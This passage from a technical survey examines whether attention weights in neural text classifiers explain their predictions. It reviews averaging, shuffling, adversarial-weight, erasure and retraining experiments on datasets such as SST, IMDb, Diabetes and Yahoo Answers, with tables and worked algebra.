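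Sun and Lu follow the term $\alpha_t (s_t - z)$, which appears throughout their equations, across a whole training set. A word that occurs almost only in negative texts is pushed in the same direction nearly every time. Each push is multiplied by one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a text that the model already classifies correctly with 99% confidence contributes only a hundredth of the maximum. This suggests that a dataset on which averaging works well pushes the weights only slightly, since most of its texts soon contribute very little.

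The same circularity could cause problems on long texts. Barnfield and colleagues start training from a plain average, and the classifier's first, partial estimate of the signal steers attention toward it. The quality of that estimate falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so attention starts out weakest on long texts, which need it most.

Attention can learn sensible weights even on a dataset that does not need them, because training can still put a little pressure on the model to do so. Sun and Lu varied their scaling factor, which divides all the attention scores. At 10 the model can weight words very unequally, and at 10,000 the weights are almost equal. In a model without an encoder, raising the factor from 10 to 10,000 lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 79.6% on SST but made no real difference on IMDb (89.2% and 89.3%) or on hockey against baseball (92.8% both times). On a three-way newsgroup task with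 posts about motorcycles, medicine and guns, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.5%. But with the factor at 10, words typical of one newsgroup still tended to get higher attention scores than neutral words.

With a large factor, the words tied to a label ended up with strong evidence instead. That evidence made up for the nearly equal weights, but a heatmap would not show it.

The loss on SST fits the example of a sentence with one telling word, but it comes from single training runs, and with a test set of 1,821 sentences, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Factors of 20, 50 and 100 gave accuracies between 80.8% and 81.4%. The loss from equal weights on SST could well be closer to one point, as in the BiLSTM experiments.

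### What an encoder changes

The argument so far assumes that useful evidence stays where it appears in the text, but a BiLSTM can spread it. After reading "diabetes", the network can carry that information forward into many of the hidden states that follow. If the evidence from the three words in the imagined summary reached 60 hidden states, the plain average would have a ratio of about 5.6 instead of 0.28, ignoring any noise carried along with it. The encoder would then have already selected the useful evidence, so the attention layer would have little left to do.

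There is some evidence that recurrent encoders spread the signal across many hidden states. Serrano and Smith compared them, since they read the whole text, with convolutional encoders that combined each word with only the two words on either side. They usually had to remove a far larger share of the hidden states to change a decision when the encoder was recurrent, and inferred that such encoders spread the signal widely. On Diabetes, the model with equal weights scores 0.706 with a BiLSTM, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter got only 0.404 from a word-by-word network with equal weights. A model that always answered "yes" would score 0.33. Averaging the words of a discharge summary therefore works almost as badly as the arithmetic suggests, and the encoder makes up most of the loss. Whether a dataset needs attention thus depends on the encoder that precedes the attention layer.

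An encoder can also reverse the evidence a word gives depending on its context, which attention weights cannot do. Consider four reviews, "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", and a model that gives each word a fixed amount of evidence. The first two reviews require positive evidence for "good" and negative evidence for "bad". The weighted average for "not good" can then be negative only if "not" has negative evidence, but the average for "not bad" can be positive only if "not" has positive evidence. No single value satisfies both, whatever the weights are. A BiLSTM avoids this conflict because its hidden state at "good" can be different when "not" comes before it.

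In *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026) model sentiment using pairs of words as the basic unit. Each pair has a polarity, such as +1 for "very good" and −1 for "not good". A pair counts only if its two words are grammatically connected, and the probability of a connection depends on how well their vectors match. The label is the sign of the sum of the connected pairs' polarities. They call this a "bag-of-interactions" and offer it as an example of a task their theory covers, but they don't fit it to any reviews.

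If real sentiment works like this, it poses a harder selection problem than topic. A 19-word sentence contains 171 pairs of words, most of them meaningless. But ordinary single-text attention weights individual words, so the encoder has to combine words into pairs before the attention layer can weight the pairs. A sentiment dataset could therefore depend heavily on its encoder and still have little need for learned attention weights.

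### Accuracy without context

Serrano and Smith trained models with and without an encoder on Yahoo Answers and on three review datasets where the task is to predict the rating. Their IMDb data has ten rating levels and is different from the two-class IMDb task. The hierarchical models have separate attention layers for words and sentences, and the flat models have a single layer over all the words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

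| Dataset | Average words | Classes | Hierarchical: recurrent / convolutional / none | Loss without encoder | Flat: recurrent / convolutional / none | Loss without encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 104 | 10 | 74.6 / 72.8 / 73.1 | 1.5 | 75.5 / 73.1 / 72.3 | 3.2 |
| IMDb ratings | 395 | 10 | 50.3 / 48.9 / 46.1 | 4.2 | 49.1 / 48.2 / 45.4 | 3.7 |
| Amazon | 73 | 5 | 56.9 / 55.3 / 51.2 | 5.7 | 56.6 / 54.4 / 50.2 | 6.4 |
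| Yelp | 125 | 5 | 63.0 / 61.0 / 58.6 | 4.4 | 62.3 / 60.7 / 58.2 | 4.1 |

Because all of these models keep their learned attention, the losses measure how much a dataset depends on context (the influence of other words on each hidden state), not how much performance would drop with equal attention weights.

In the hierarchical models, predicting topics clearly requires less context than predicting ratings. The evidence from the flat models is much weaker. Removing the encoder lowers accuracy by 3.2 points on Yahoo Answers and 3.7 on IMDb, a difference small enough to be chance, given one training run per model and 13,548 test reviews for IMDb. Yahoo Answers also has far fewer errors to begin with, so its error rate rises proportionally more, by 13%, compared with 7% on IMDb and 11% on Yelp. By that measure, context matters more for the topic dataset than for two of the three review datasets.

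The convolutional models combine each word with two neighbors on either side. On all three review datasets, this recovers more than half of the performance lost without an encoder, in both the flat and hierarchical models. On Yahoo Answers, it recovers a quarter of the lost performance in the flat model and none in the hierarchical one. One would expect this if ratings, unlike topics, depend on phrases such as "not good".

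Longer texts do not need more context in these datasets. Amazon has the shortest reviews and the largest losses, perhaps because people state their verdict more than once in a long review, so misreading one phrase does less harm.

### Bags of words and shuffled texts

A more drastic test removes word order. In *Baseline Needs More Love*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018) averaged each text's word embeddings and passed the result to a small classifier, with no encoder and no attention. The table compares this classifier's accuracy with the published scores of a 29-layer convolutional network on the longer texts and a much shallower one on single sentences.

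| Dataset | Label | Average words | Classes | Averaged embeddings | Convolutional network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Topic | 43 | 4 | 91.7 | 91.3 | +0.4 |
| Yahoo Answers | Topic | 104 | 10 | 73.1 | 73.4 | −0.3 |
| Yelp, polarity | Sentiment | 138 | 2 | 93.6 | 95.7 | −2.1 |
| Yelp, rating | Sentiment | 152 | 5 | 60.7 | 64.3 | −3.6 |
| Subj | Subjective or objective | 23 | 2 | 92.5 | 93.4 | −0.9 |
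| TREC | Type of question | 10 | 6 | 92.2 | 93.6 | −1.4 |
| MR | Sentiment | 20 | 2 | 77.6 | 81.5 | −3.9 |
| SST | Sentiment | 19 | 2 | 83.9 | 88.1 | −4.2 |

Here the type of label predicts the result. Subj, MR and SST are especially useful to compare because all three consist of single sentences of about 20 words, with two classes and roughly 10,000 training examples. Averaging lowers accuracy by about four points on the sentiment datasets, MR and SST, and by about one point on Subj, which labels subjectivity. The difference between label types is again smaller in relative terms, since the error rate rises by just over a fifth on both TREC and MR.

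A convolutional network can also pick out the strongest signal in a text, so these differences don't show how much comes from word order and how much from selection. To separate the two, Shen and colleagues also trained an LSTM on texts with shuffled words and tested it on normal ones. Accuracy on Yahoo Answers barely changed (72.8% without shuffling, 72.9% with it), but on Yelp polarity it fell from 95.1% to 93.5%, almost exactly the score of averaged embeddings. So word order seems to account for nearly all of the LSTM's advantage on Yelp. The model got one Yelp review wrong only when it was trained on shuffled text. The review praises the friendly staff, calls the food just okay and not great, and wonders why everyone likes the place. Most of its opinion words are positive, but the verdict depends on how they combine.

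They also tried replacing the average with the largest value in each embedding dimension over all the words. This did no better than the average on either Yahoo Answers or Yelp polarity. On Yelp polarity, selecting among phrases instead of single words did help. Averaging within short windows of consecutive words and then taking the largest values raised the score to 95.8%, slightly above the 29-layer network's.

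*Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification* (Galke and Scherp, 2021) shows a less clear line between topic and sentiment. Galke and Scherp trained a network with one wide hidden layer on word counts, using four topic datasets and MR. It scored 1 to 13 points higher than published LSTM results on the topic datasets and 0.6 points lower on MR. They also compared it with BERT, a network that is first trained on large amounts of text and relates all the words of a text to each other through many layers of attention. BERT beat the word-count network by 9.9 points on MR. On topics, its lead ranged from 0.8 points on R8, a set of Reuters news with eight categories, to 7.5 on Ohsumed, a set of medical abstracts with 23 disease categories.

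BERT gets word order only from position information added to its input, and Galke and Scherp also fine-tuned a version without it. That version scored 6.3 points lower on both MR and Ohsumed, 5.7 lower on the full twenty-way newsgroup task, and at most 1.5 lower on the two Reuters sets. Two of the four topic datasets, Ohsumed and the newsgroups, therefore lost about as much as MR, the sentiment dataset. Part of the drop may come from removing positions from a network that was trained with them, but this would explain the differences between datasets only if it did much more damage on medical abstracts than on Reuters news.

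*Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (2022), a comparative review, provides further counterexamples. The best version of the word-count network trailed BERT by 4.5 points on New York Times articles, 5.9 on a large Reuters collection and 12.8 on WOS, a set of scientific abstracts. The WOS gap is larger than the one on MR. BERT's pretraining may help more on some subjects than on others, so word order may not explain all of these gaps. Still, the results show that a bag of words is not always enough to predict topic labels well.

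### Topic against sentiment as a predictor

In the ablation by Wiegreffe and Pinter, equal attention weights reduced performance least on the two news tasks, somewhat more on the two sentiment tasks and most on the two diagnoses. The type of label could explain this order, but so could text length, which increases in nearly the same order. Ranking the six tasks by length and by performance drop gives a Kendall's tau of 0.6, and a random ordering would match at least that well about 7% of the time. These six datasets can't separate the two explanations. SST might have separated them, because it has short texts and a sentiment label, but its drop is almost the same as that of the news task of telling hockey from baseball.

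The comparison in Serrano and Smith has a similar weakness. Their only topic dataset has ten distinct categories, while their sentiment labels are points on a scale. It is easier to mistake four stars for five than sports for politics, and a slight loss of information may be enough to cause the first mistake.

The better-controlled experiments, on single sentences and shuffled texts, support a narrower claim: sentiment labels usually depend more on local word order than broad topic labels do. This is a reason to use an encoder, but it does not show that learned attention weights are needed. On Yelp ratings, for example, removing the encoder lowers the score by over four points, but the score fell only 0.5 points when Vashishth and colleagues kept the encoder and trained a single-layer model with equal attention weights.

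The share of relevant words in a document explains which labels survive averaging more naturally than the type of label does, although the values of $k$ in the arithmetic are guesses. The diagnoses are the hardest cases for a rule based on label type. Whether a patient has diabetes is largely a question of topic, like the disease categories of Ohsumed, yet the diabetes label does not survive averaging as those categories do. A news article is mostly about its subject, whereas a discharge summary also covers the rest of the patient's stay.

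An experiment could test this by changing the share of relevant words without changing the label. Padding AG News articles with unrelated text to 1,858 tokens would lower the ratio for the imagined news item from 6 to about 0.8, and equal weights should then begin to reduce accuracy, at least with a weak encoder. Cutting discharge summaries to the passages that mention diabetes or its treatment should shrink the gap on Diabetes. If the type of label mattered instead, neither change would make much difference.

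## Changing the weights by shuffling, erasing and retraining

If averaging leaves a label unchanged, most other changes to the attention weights should too. Jain and Wallace made such changes in trained models. For each text, they ran the encoder once, kept its hidden states, and shuffled the learned attention weights 100 times. They measured the TVD between each new prediction and the original, then took the median.

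### Shuffled weights

Jain and Wallace found many texts where shuffling the attention weights hardly changed the prediction, even when one word held most of the weight. In one example, a negative film review, "waste" stands out on the heatmap and the model predicts a 0.01 probability that the review is positive. Shuffling the weights changes this probability by a median of 0.006. The clearest exception was the positive Diabetes cases, where shuffling changed the predictions a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words indicate diabetes very reliably, so the predicted probability drops when those words lose their weight.

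These results don't necessarily contradict the 5.1-point drop in accuracy that Vashishth and colleagues found when they shuffled weights on IMDb. The typical change can be tiny even if one review in twenty gets a different label, and a median doesn't reflect the rare shuffles that have the largest effect.

The logistic function also hides some of the change. In the review with "waste", a probability of 0.01 corresponds to a weighted sum of about −4.6. If the probability rises by 0.006, the sum rises to about −4.1, so about a tenth of the negative evidence is gone. The same rise in the sum would increase a probability of 0.50 to 0.62.

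### Why a small change is hard to interpret

In a two-class model, the prediction depends on the weighted sum of the evidence, $z = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t$. A shuffle gives every token the same chance of receiving any particular weight, so over many shuffles the sum averages out to the plain mean of the evidence, $\bar{s}$. The average drop in the sum, and the variance of the shuffled sums, are

$$z - \bar{s} = \sum_t \left(\alpha_t - \tfrac{1}{T}\right)(s_t - \bar{s}), \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \left(\sum_t \alpha_t^2 - \tfrac{1}{T}\right) \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}{T-1}$$

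Both are zero if every token carries the same evidence, however uneven the weights are. So a small change after shuffling can mean either that the weights aren't higher on the tokens with the strongest evidence, or that strong evidence is spread throughout the text.

A hypothetical 36-word business story has 12 business words. Each carries evidence of 12, the other words carry none, and the attention layer divides its weight equally among the business words. The heatmap then shades exactly the words that produce the answer. The weighted sum of the evidence is 12, so the probability of "business" is almost 1. After a shuffle, the sum equals the number of business words that receive weight, which is typically four. A sum of four gives a probability of 0.98, so the median TVD is only about 0.02.

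In a made-up example, a discharge summary has 1,858 tokens. Three of them each carry evidence of 12 for diabetes and share all the attention weight, while every other token carries −2. Shuffling nearly always moves the weight to other tokens, so the weighted sum falls from 12 to −2 and the probability of diabetes falls from almost 1 to 0.12. In a second summary, every token carries −2, so shuffling changes nothing. These numbers reproduce the contrast between positive and negative cases. The model predicts "no" for the second summary because no token is evidence for diabetes. A heatmap can't show this because the weights must sum to 1, so some tokens always receive weight.

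The main difficulty with the shuffling test is that, where many words carry the label, we should expect a small change even if attention is faithful. A large change shows that the model uses its weights, but a small one is weak evidence that it doesn't. In the business story, moving all the weight to the 24 other words would still lower the probability to 0.5.

In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) consider a model more interpretable if its predictions change easily when its attention weights are changed, because a prediction that few sets of weights can produce has fewer candidate explanations. That makes sense for comparing two models on the same dataset, but comparing datasets this way would mostly show how redundant their texts are.

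### Different weights for the same prediction

Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights that differ as much as possible from the learned ones while the prediction stays nearly the same. With the hidden states still fixed, their program adjusts $k$ candidate sets of weights for each text to solve

$$\text{maximize} \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}^{(i)}, \hat{y}) \le \epsilon$$

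The first term increases with the candidates' distance from the learned weights. The second increases with their distance from each other, to keep them from all concentrating on the same tokens. For classification, $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The result for each text is the largest JSD among the candidates within this limit.

Many texts had a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69. In the published examples from SST, IMDb, 20 Newsgroups and AG News, the new weights changed the probability by 0.001 to 0.006. The search was only slightly less successful on texts where one token had a very large weight. Diabetes was the exception again, with low JSDs for positive cases and high ones for negative cases.

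Such a search must fail on "A terrible film", where the evidence is −3 for "terrible" and 0.1 for each of the other words. The learned weights give a sum of −2.34. To keep the probability within 0.01, any other weights must leave at least 0.75 on "terrible", so their JSD from the learned weights is at most about 0.05. If the review called the film "terrible" and "dreadful", with evidence of −3 for both, weight could move from one word to the other without changing the prediction. So the search succeeds when other hidden states carry evidence about as strong as that of the most heavily weighted one.

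Those other states can belong to uninformative words. In the review with "waste", the search moves the weight to "was", and the probability stays at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. But a BiLSTM can carry evidence from "waste" to other positions, and the state at "was" may contain some of it. The unchanged probability is therefore a good reason to distrust a heatmap over words, but a weaker reason to doubt that the weights describe which hidden states the model relied on.

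The limit of 0.01 is also looser when the model is confident. For a review with a probability of 0.01, the weighted sum can rise from −4.6 to −3.9 or fall by any amount. At 0.50, the sum can move by only 0.04 in either direction. Confident models therefore look easier to manipulate, and the models are usually confident on most of these datasets.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer itself may be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights. They also accept that the search may sometimes find a second valid explanation, but they think a model should then highlight both.

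### Erasing items until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith asked the narrower question of whether the weights rank the hidden states by their importance to the decision. They erased a hidden state by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. The erased states represent words in their flat models. In their hierarchical models they represent sentences, because Serrano and Smith changed only the last attention layer.

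For a two-class model, we can work out what erasing token $t$ does to the sum:

$$z_{\text{new}} - z = \frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}\,(z - s_t)$$

Erasing a token moves the sum away from that token's evidence, so erasing one with a large weight makes little difference if its evidence is close to the sum. That may be why Serrano and Smith found that erasing the highest-weighted item nearly always changed the predicted probabilities more than erasing a random one, but often only slightly more, even when the two weights differed by 0.4.

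They then counted decision flips, which are changes in the predicted label. The table shows the percentage of test texts in each category for the hierarchical model with a recurrent encoder.

| Dataset | Only the top sentence flips the decision | Only a random sentence does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (topic) | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDb ratings | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
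| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When erasing only one of the two sentences flips the decision, it is usually the one with the higher weight. The ratio is almost nine to one for IMDb ratings and about seven to one for Yahoo Answers, but less than three to one for Amazon. Yet in at least 84% of texts, erasing either sentence alone leaves the decision unchanged. Serrano and Smith call this startling, since the average text has between 4 and 16 sentences, and they attribute it partly to redundant evidence.

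Later accounts sometimes exaggerate these results. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, reports that removing low-attention tokens "sometimes caused catastrophic failures". In the table, at most 2.7% of texts have a decision that flips when a random sentence's weight is erased but not when the top sentence's weight is erased.

Redundancy makes flips from single erasures hard to interpret, as it does with shuffling. Serrano and Smith's next test is less affected by this problem. They erased items one after another until the decision flipped, and compared four orders: by attention weight, by gradient, by the product of the two, and at random. A redundant text takes many erasures in any order. But if another order flips the decision sooner than the attention order, the attention order does not put the most important items first, however redundant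 the text is.

The gradient is the rate at which the probability of the predicted class rises as an item's weight increases. In a two-class model, it is proportional to the item's evidence for that class. The gradient order therefore ranks items by evidence alone, while the attention order ranks them by weight alone. The product of gradient and weight combines both and corresponds to $\alpha_t s_t$, the amount an item contributes to the sum. Attention is at a disadvantage in this comparison because a heavily weighted item can be evidence against the decision, and erasing it makes the decision less likely to change.

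The attention order usually beat the random order but often did much worse than the other two orders. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Attention did particularly badly on Yahoo Answers in the hierarchical models.

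Attention looks better when only the top item is erased. In 14 of the 24 models (a total that includes those without an encoder), erasing the top item by attention flipped more decisions than erasing the top item by gradient. Erasing the top item by product flipped more decisions than attention in every model. In the flat recurrent models on Yahoo Answers, it flipped 13.8% of decisions, compared with 9.3% for attention and 7.7% for the gradient. The weights therefore contain useful information, but readers also need to know the evidence, which a heatmap leaves out.

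Serrano and Smith note that their test covers only the class the model predicted. A high weight could also mark an item that pushes strongly toward another class. This is a limitation, but people who use a heatmap to explain a prediction usually read it as a list of reasons for that prediction.

Erasure tests are still a common way to defend attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats the argument that attention is one explanation among several, and supports it by removing the highest-weighted sentences of a legal case and checking how the predictions change. Such a test is more informative if it also measures the effect of removing random sentences and of removing the sentences that another method ranks highest.

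### The reach of the encoder

In the flat recurrent models, Serrano and Smith often had to erase a very large share of the words before the decision flipped, whichever order they used. The convolutional models needed far fewer erasures, as expected if recurrent encoders spread evidence widely, and the models without an encoder needed fewer still. In the models without an encoder, erasing words in order of attention worked about as well as erasing them in order of gradient, or better, but ordering them by the product of attention and gradient often worked better than attention alone.

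The next table gives the percentage of decisions that flip when the top item by attention disappears.

| Dataset | Hierarchical: recurrent / convolutional / none | Flat: recurrent / convolutional / none |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (topic) | 9.2 / 4.5 / 20.7 | 9.3 / 7.2 / 6.5 |
| IMDb ratings | 14.4 / 18.1 / 41.4 | 14.6 / 17.5 / 27.9 |
| Amazon | 10.3 / 17.5 / 39.6 | 7.9 / 8.1 / 27.3 |
| Yelp | 10.4 / 14.4 / 26.4 | 8.3 / 12.9 / 15.5 |

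On the three review datasets, erasing a single item flips the prediction much more often in the models without an encoder. These models are easier to disturb in general, so the difference does not show that their attention is more faithful. In the hierarchical Amazon model, removing the encoder raises the share of predictions that flip from 10.3% to 39.6% when the sentence with the most attention is erased, and from 5.4% to 19.8% when a random sentence is erased. Both grow by a factor of almost four. Comparing the orders in which items are erased gives better evidence that the encoder affects how well attention ranks importance.

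Removing the encoder makes flips rarer only in the flat Yahoo Answers model. Serrano and Smith suggest that words such as "computer" and "basketball" identify a topic much more clearly than "like" or "love" separates a rating of 8 from a rating of 9. If so, much of the redundancy in topic questions is in the texts themselves and remains without the encoder, while more of the redundancy in reviews comes from the encoder.

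### Retraining from other random starts

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had no baseline for how much attention weights vary from one training run to another. To get one, they trained eight models on each dataset from different random starting points and compared their attention weights.

Across random seeds, the weights stayed much the same on SST but varied a great deal for negative cases on Diabetes, which makes the high JSDs that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive. This fits the imagined summary with no sign of diabetes, where the weights must sum to one but it makes no difference which words receive them. The heatmap for such a case depends largely on the seed. If the weights change with the seed and the predictions do not, the heatmap can't show which words the prediction depends on.

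### Training rival models

Instead of overwriting the weights for each text, Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete rival models. Each rival learns to copy the predictions of a normally trained model while keeping its attention weights different. Its training loss on a text is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the rival and $b$ the original. KL is the divergence from which the JSD is built, and it grows especially large when the rival gives weight to tokens that the original all but ignores. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. At $\lambda = 0.001$, training accepts an extra 0.001 of TVD for each extra unit of KL. At $\lambda = 0$, the rival only copies predictions.

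One set of parameters now has to produce the weights for every text, which is much harder than finding new weights for each text separately. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method puts all the weight on one arbitrary token, while the retrained model gives several tokens weights above 0.1.

The middle column of the table shows the rival with the highest F1 among those whose average JSD from the original exceeds 0.4. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared the rivals on the test set, so these F1 scores may be slightly too high.

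| Dataset | $\lambda = 0$: TVD / JSD | Best rival with JSD above 0.4: F1 / TVD / JSD | $\lambda = 0.001$: F1 / TVD / JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.032 / 0.075 | 0.823 / 0.036 / 0.514 | 0.815 / 0.038 / 0.623 |
| IMDb | 0.011 / 0.043 | 0.906 / 0.014 / 0.405 | 0.905 / 0.022 / 0.615 |
| Anemia | 0.008 / 0.056 | 0.942 / 0.017 / 0.481 | 0.938 / 0.030 / 0.576 |
| Diabetes | 0.012 / 0.098 | 0.775 / 0.015 / 0.409 | 0.690 / 0.051 / 0.646 |

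The best rivals match the original models' F1 to within 0.01, with a TVD of only 0.014 to 0.036. These TVDs overstate the effect of changing the weights, because even a rival trained only to copy the original's predictions copies them imperfectly. On IMDb, raising the JSD from 0.043 to 0.405 adds just 0.003 to the TVD.

Larger differences in the weights raise the TVD more, and the increase varies by dataset. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the TVD exceeds that of the pure copy by 0.006 on SST, 0.011 on IMDb, 0.022 on Anemia and 0.039 on Diabetes. Equal weights reduced F1 in the same order, least on SST and most on Diabetes. Neely and Schouten's proposed plot would show this pattern if models that depend more on attention were harder to imitate with other weights. But four datasets have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into a given order at random, and the best rivals in the middle column don't show the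 pattern.

SST stands out because its attention weights can change a lot with almost no effect on the predictions. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 makes the JSD jump from 0.150 to 0.514 while the TVD stays at 0.036, and even at $\lambda = 1$ the TVD is only 0.039. A model with equal weights does better than the trained rivals at combining different weights with similar predictions. Normal training on SST finds nearly the same weights with every random seed, even though the rivals show that many other weights would have worked.

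Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, though less easy than Jain and Wallace's results suggested. As they expected, attention was hardest to manipulate on positive Diabetes cases. They say the rival weights should be a warning to researchers who want attention to provide the one true account of a prediction.

That seems right, but a rival model has its own encoder, and its unusual weights may accurately reflect how it works. Its existence proves that the dataset and the model design don't determine the weights, but not that the original model's weights are a wrong description of how that model works.

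Tutek and Šnajder reran this experiment and drew few conclusions from it. They point out that a rival model trained to copy the original's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which probably pushes it toward similar patterns in the data and similar attention. If so, the experiment underestimates how different the weights could be. They add that a high JSD could mean that the new weights fall on irrelevant words or on a second set of relevant ones. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reproduced the experiment on single-text classification datasets but could not produce different weights for question answering or natural language inference.

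### Learned weights as a guide for a simpler model

To test whether the rivals' weights are as informative as the original ones, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately and so can't use context. They averaged the layer's outputs with fixed weights from another source, such as the original model or a rival, in both training and testing. If the weights pick out words that indicate the label on their own, this network should do well. The table gives F1 scores, and the adversarial weights come from the rivals with $\lambda = 0.001$.

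| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the normally trained BiLSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversarial BiLSTM model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the BiLSTM's weights work better than the ones the simple network learns itself, which work better than equal weights. The differences on SST are within the noise, but on Diabetes the BiLSTM's weights raise F1 from 0.404 to 0.753. That is also higher than the 0.706 of a BiLSTM with equal weights, so on this dataset good weights seem to help more than an encoder. These results are good evidence that normal training puts weight on words that help predict the label.

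However, the BiLSTM processes the whole text before it computes the weights, so the weights may carry some context to the simple network, which receives none directly. For example, if the BiLSTM gave "not" a high weight only in negative reviews, the simple network could learn to treat "not" as negative and benefit from the BiLSTM's interpretation of the review.

With the adversarial weights, the simple network scores 0.592 on SST and 0.700 on IMDb, the two sentiment datasets. Both scores are far below those it gets with equal weights, and a model that labeled every SST sentence positive would score 0.67. Yet the adversarial models that produced these weights classify the same texts about as well as the original models do. The likely reason for the gap is that an adversarial model can put its weight on an uninformative word whose hidden state contains a summary of the text, while the simple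 network receives only the word itself.

Anemia is the outlier in this table because its adversarial weights work as well as the normal ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive cases and to a handful of predictive words that an adversarial model can't easily replace. As a result, the adversarial weights stayed closer to the original ones, with an average JSD of 0.58 against more than 0.61 on the other datasets. This explanation is not very convincing, because the difference in JSD is small and the handful of predictive words should have the same effect on Diabetes, where the adversarial weights lower F1 by 0.25.

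Wiegreffe and Pinter take the experiment to show that adversarial weights are not as good an explanation as the original weights. The adversarial weights are worse at showing a reader which words indicate the label. But the test measures how useful the weights are to another model, not how accurately they describe the model that produced them. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side of the debate has definitive theoretical support yet.

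### Hidden states that are too similar

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) offers another explanation for why shuffling often has little effect. If the hidden states of a text are nearly identical, every weighted average of them is nearly the same, so the weights hardly matter. The encoder causes this, so it can happen even when only a few words in the text indicate the label.

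They measured similarity with conicity, which is the average cosine of the angle between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text. A value of 1 means all the states point in the same direction. Vectors with random directions give values near 0 in long texts and somewhat higher ones in short texts, where each vector makes up a larger part of the mean.

They also trained a "diversity" model, whose loss penalizes high conicity. The table compares it to an ordinary LSTM model and to a word-by-word network with learned attention. The Tweets dataset contains Twitter posts that may describe an adverse drug reaction.

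| Dataset | Conicity: ordinary / diversity / random vectors | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, diversity (%) | Accuracy, word by word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 / 0.20 / 0.25 | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 |
| IMDb | 0.69 / 0.08 / 0.08 | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.29 |
| Yelp | 0.53 / 0.06 / 0.14 | 95.60 | 95.40 | 92.85 |
| Amazon | 0.50 / 0.05 / 0.13 | 93.73 | 92.90 | 87.88 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 / 0.15 / 0.13 | 93.55 | 91.03 | 87.68 |
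| Tweets | 0.77 / 0.24 / 0.24 | 87.02 | 87.04 | 80.60 |
| Anemia | 0.46 / 0.09 / 0.02 | 88.54 | 90.09 | 88.27 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 92.31 | 91.99 | 85.39 |

The ordinary hidden states are far more alike than random vectors on every dataset. Diversity training removes most of this similarity, and shuffling the attention weights then changes the models' outputs much more. Their decisions also flip after fewer erasures when the erasing follows the order of attention. Diversity training can't make the texts less redundant, so this is good evidence that the encoder causes part of the insensitivity.

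The heatmaps also change. On Yelp, punctuation makes up 11.0% of the tokens but gets 28.6% of the ordinary model's attention, compared with 3.1% of the diversity model's. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate program to extract a small set of words from which each model could still make accurate predictions. The share of attention on these words was higher in the diversity model, rising from 28% to 76% on Tweets and from 63% to 88% on 20 Newsgroups, but only from 35% to 40% on Amazon.

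Conicity does not explain the differences between datasets very well, though. Diabetes has a higher conicity than Amazon, Yelp or Anemia, yet its positive cases were Jain and Wallace's best example of predictions that change when the weights are shuffled. IMDb has one of the highest values in the table, yet shuffling the weights of Vashishth and colleagues' single-layer model lowered its accuracy on IMDb by five points. The models differ somewhat, since the equations in Mohankumar and colleagues describe a one-directional LSTM, but these results show that similar hidden states don't always make the weights irrelevant.

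The algebra shows why. We can write each hidden state as the text's mean plus a remainder, $h_t = \bar{h} + d_t$. Because the weights sum to 1, the weighted sum of the evidence becomes

$$z = \theta^\top \bar{h} + \sum_t \alpha_t \, \theta^\top d_t$$

The shared part contributes the same amount whatever the weights are. Conicity measures how large the shared part is compared with the remainders, but the prediction depends on how both line up with $\theta$, the vector that turns hidden states into evidence. If the shared part is mostly at right angles to $\theta$, even small remainders can decide the label. The remainders aren't very small either. At a cosine of 0.69, or an angle of about 46 degrees, the remainder is roughly as long as the shared part. A better measure would be the spread of the evidence $s_t$ within each text, which determines how much shuffling can change the prediction.

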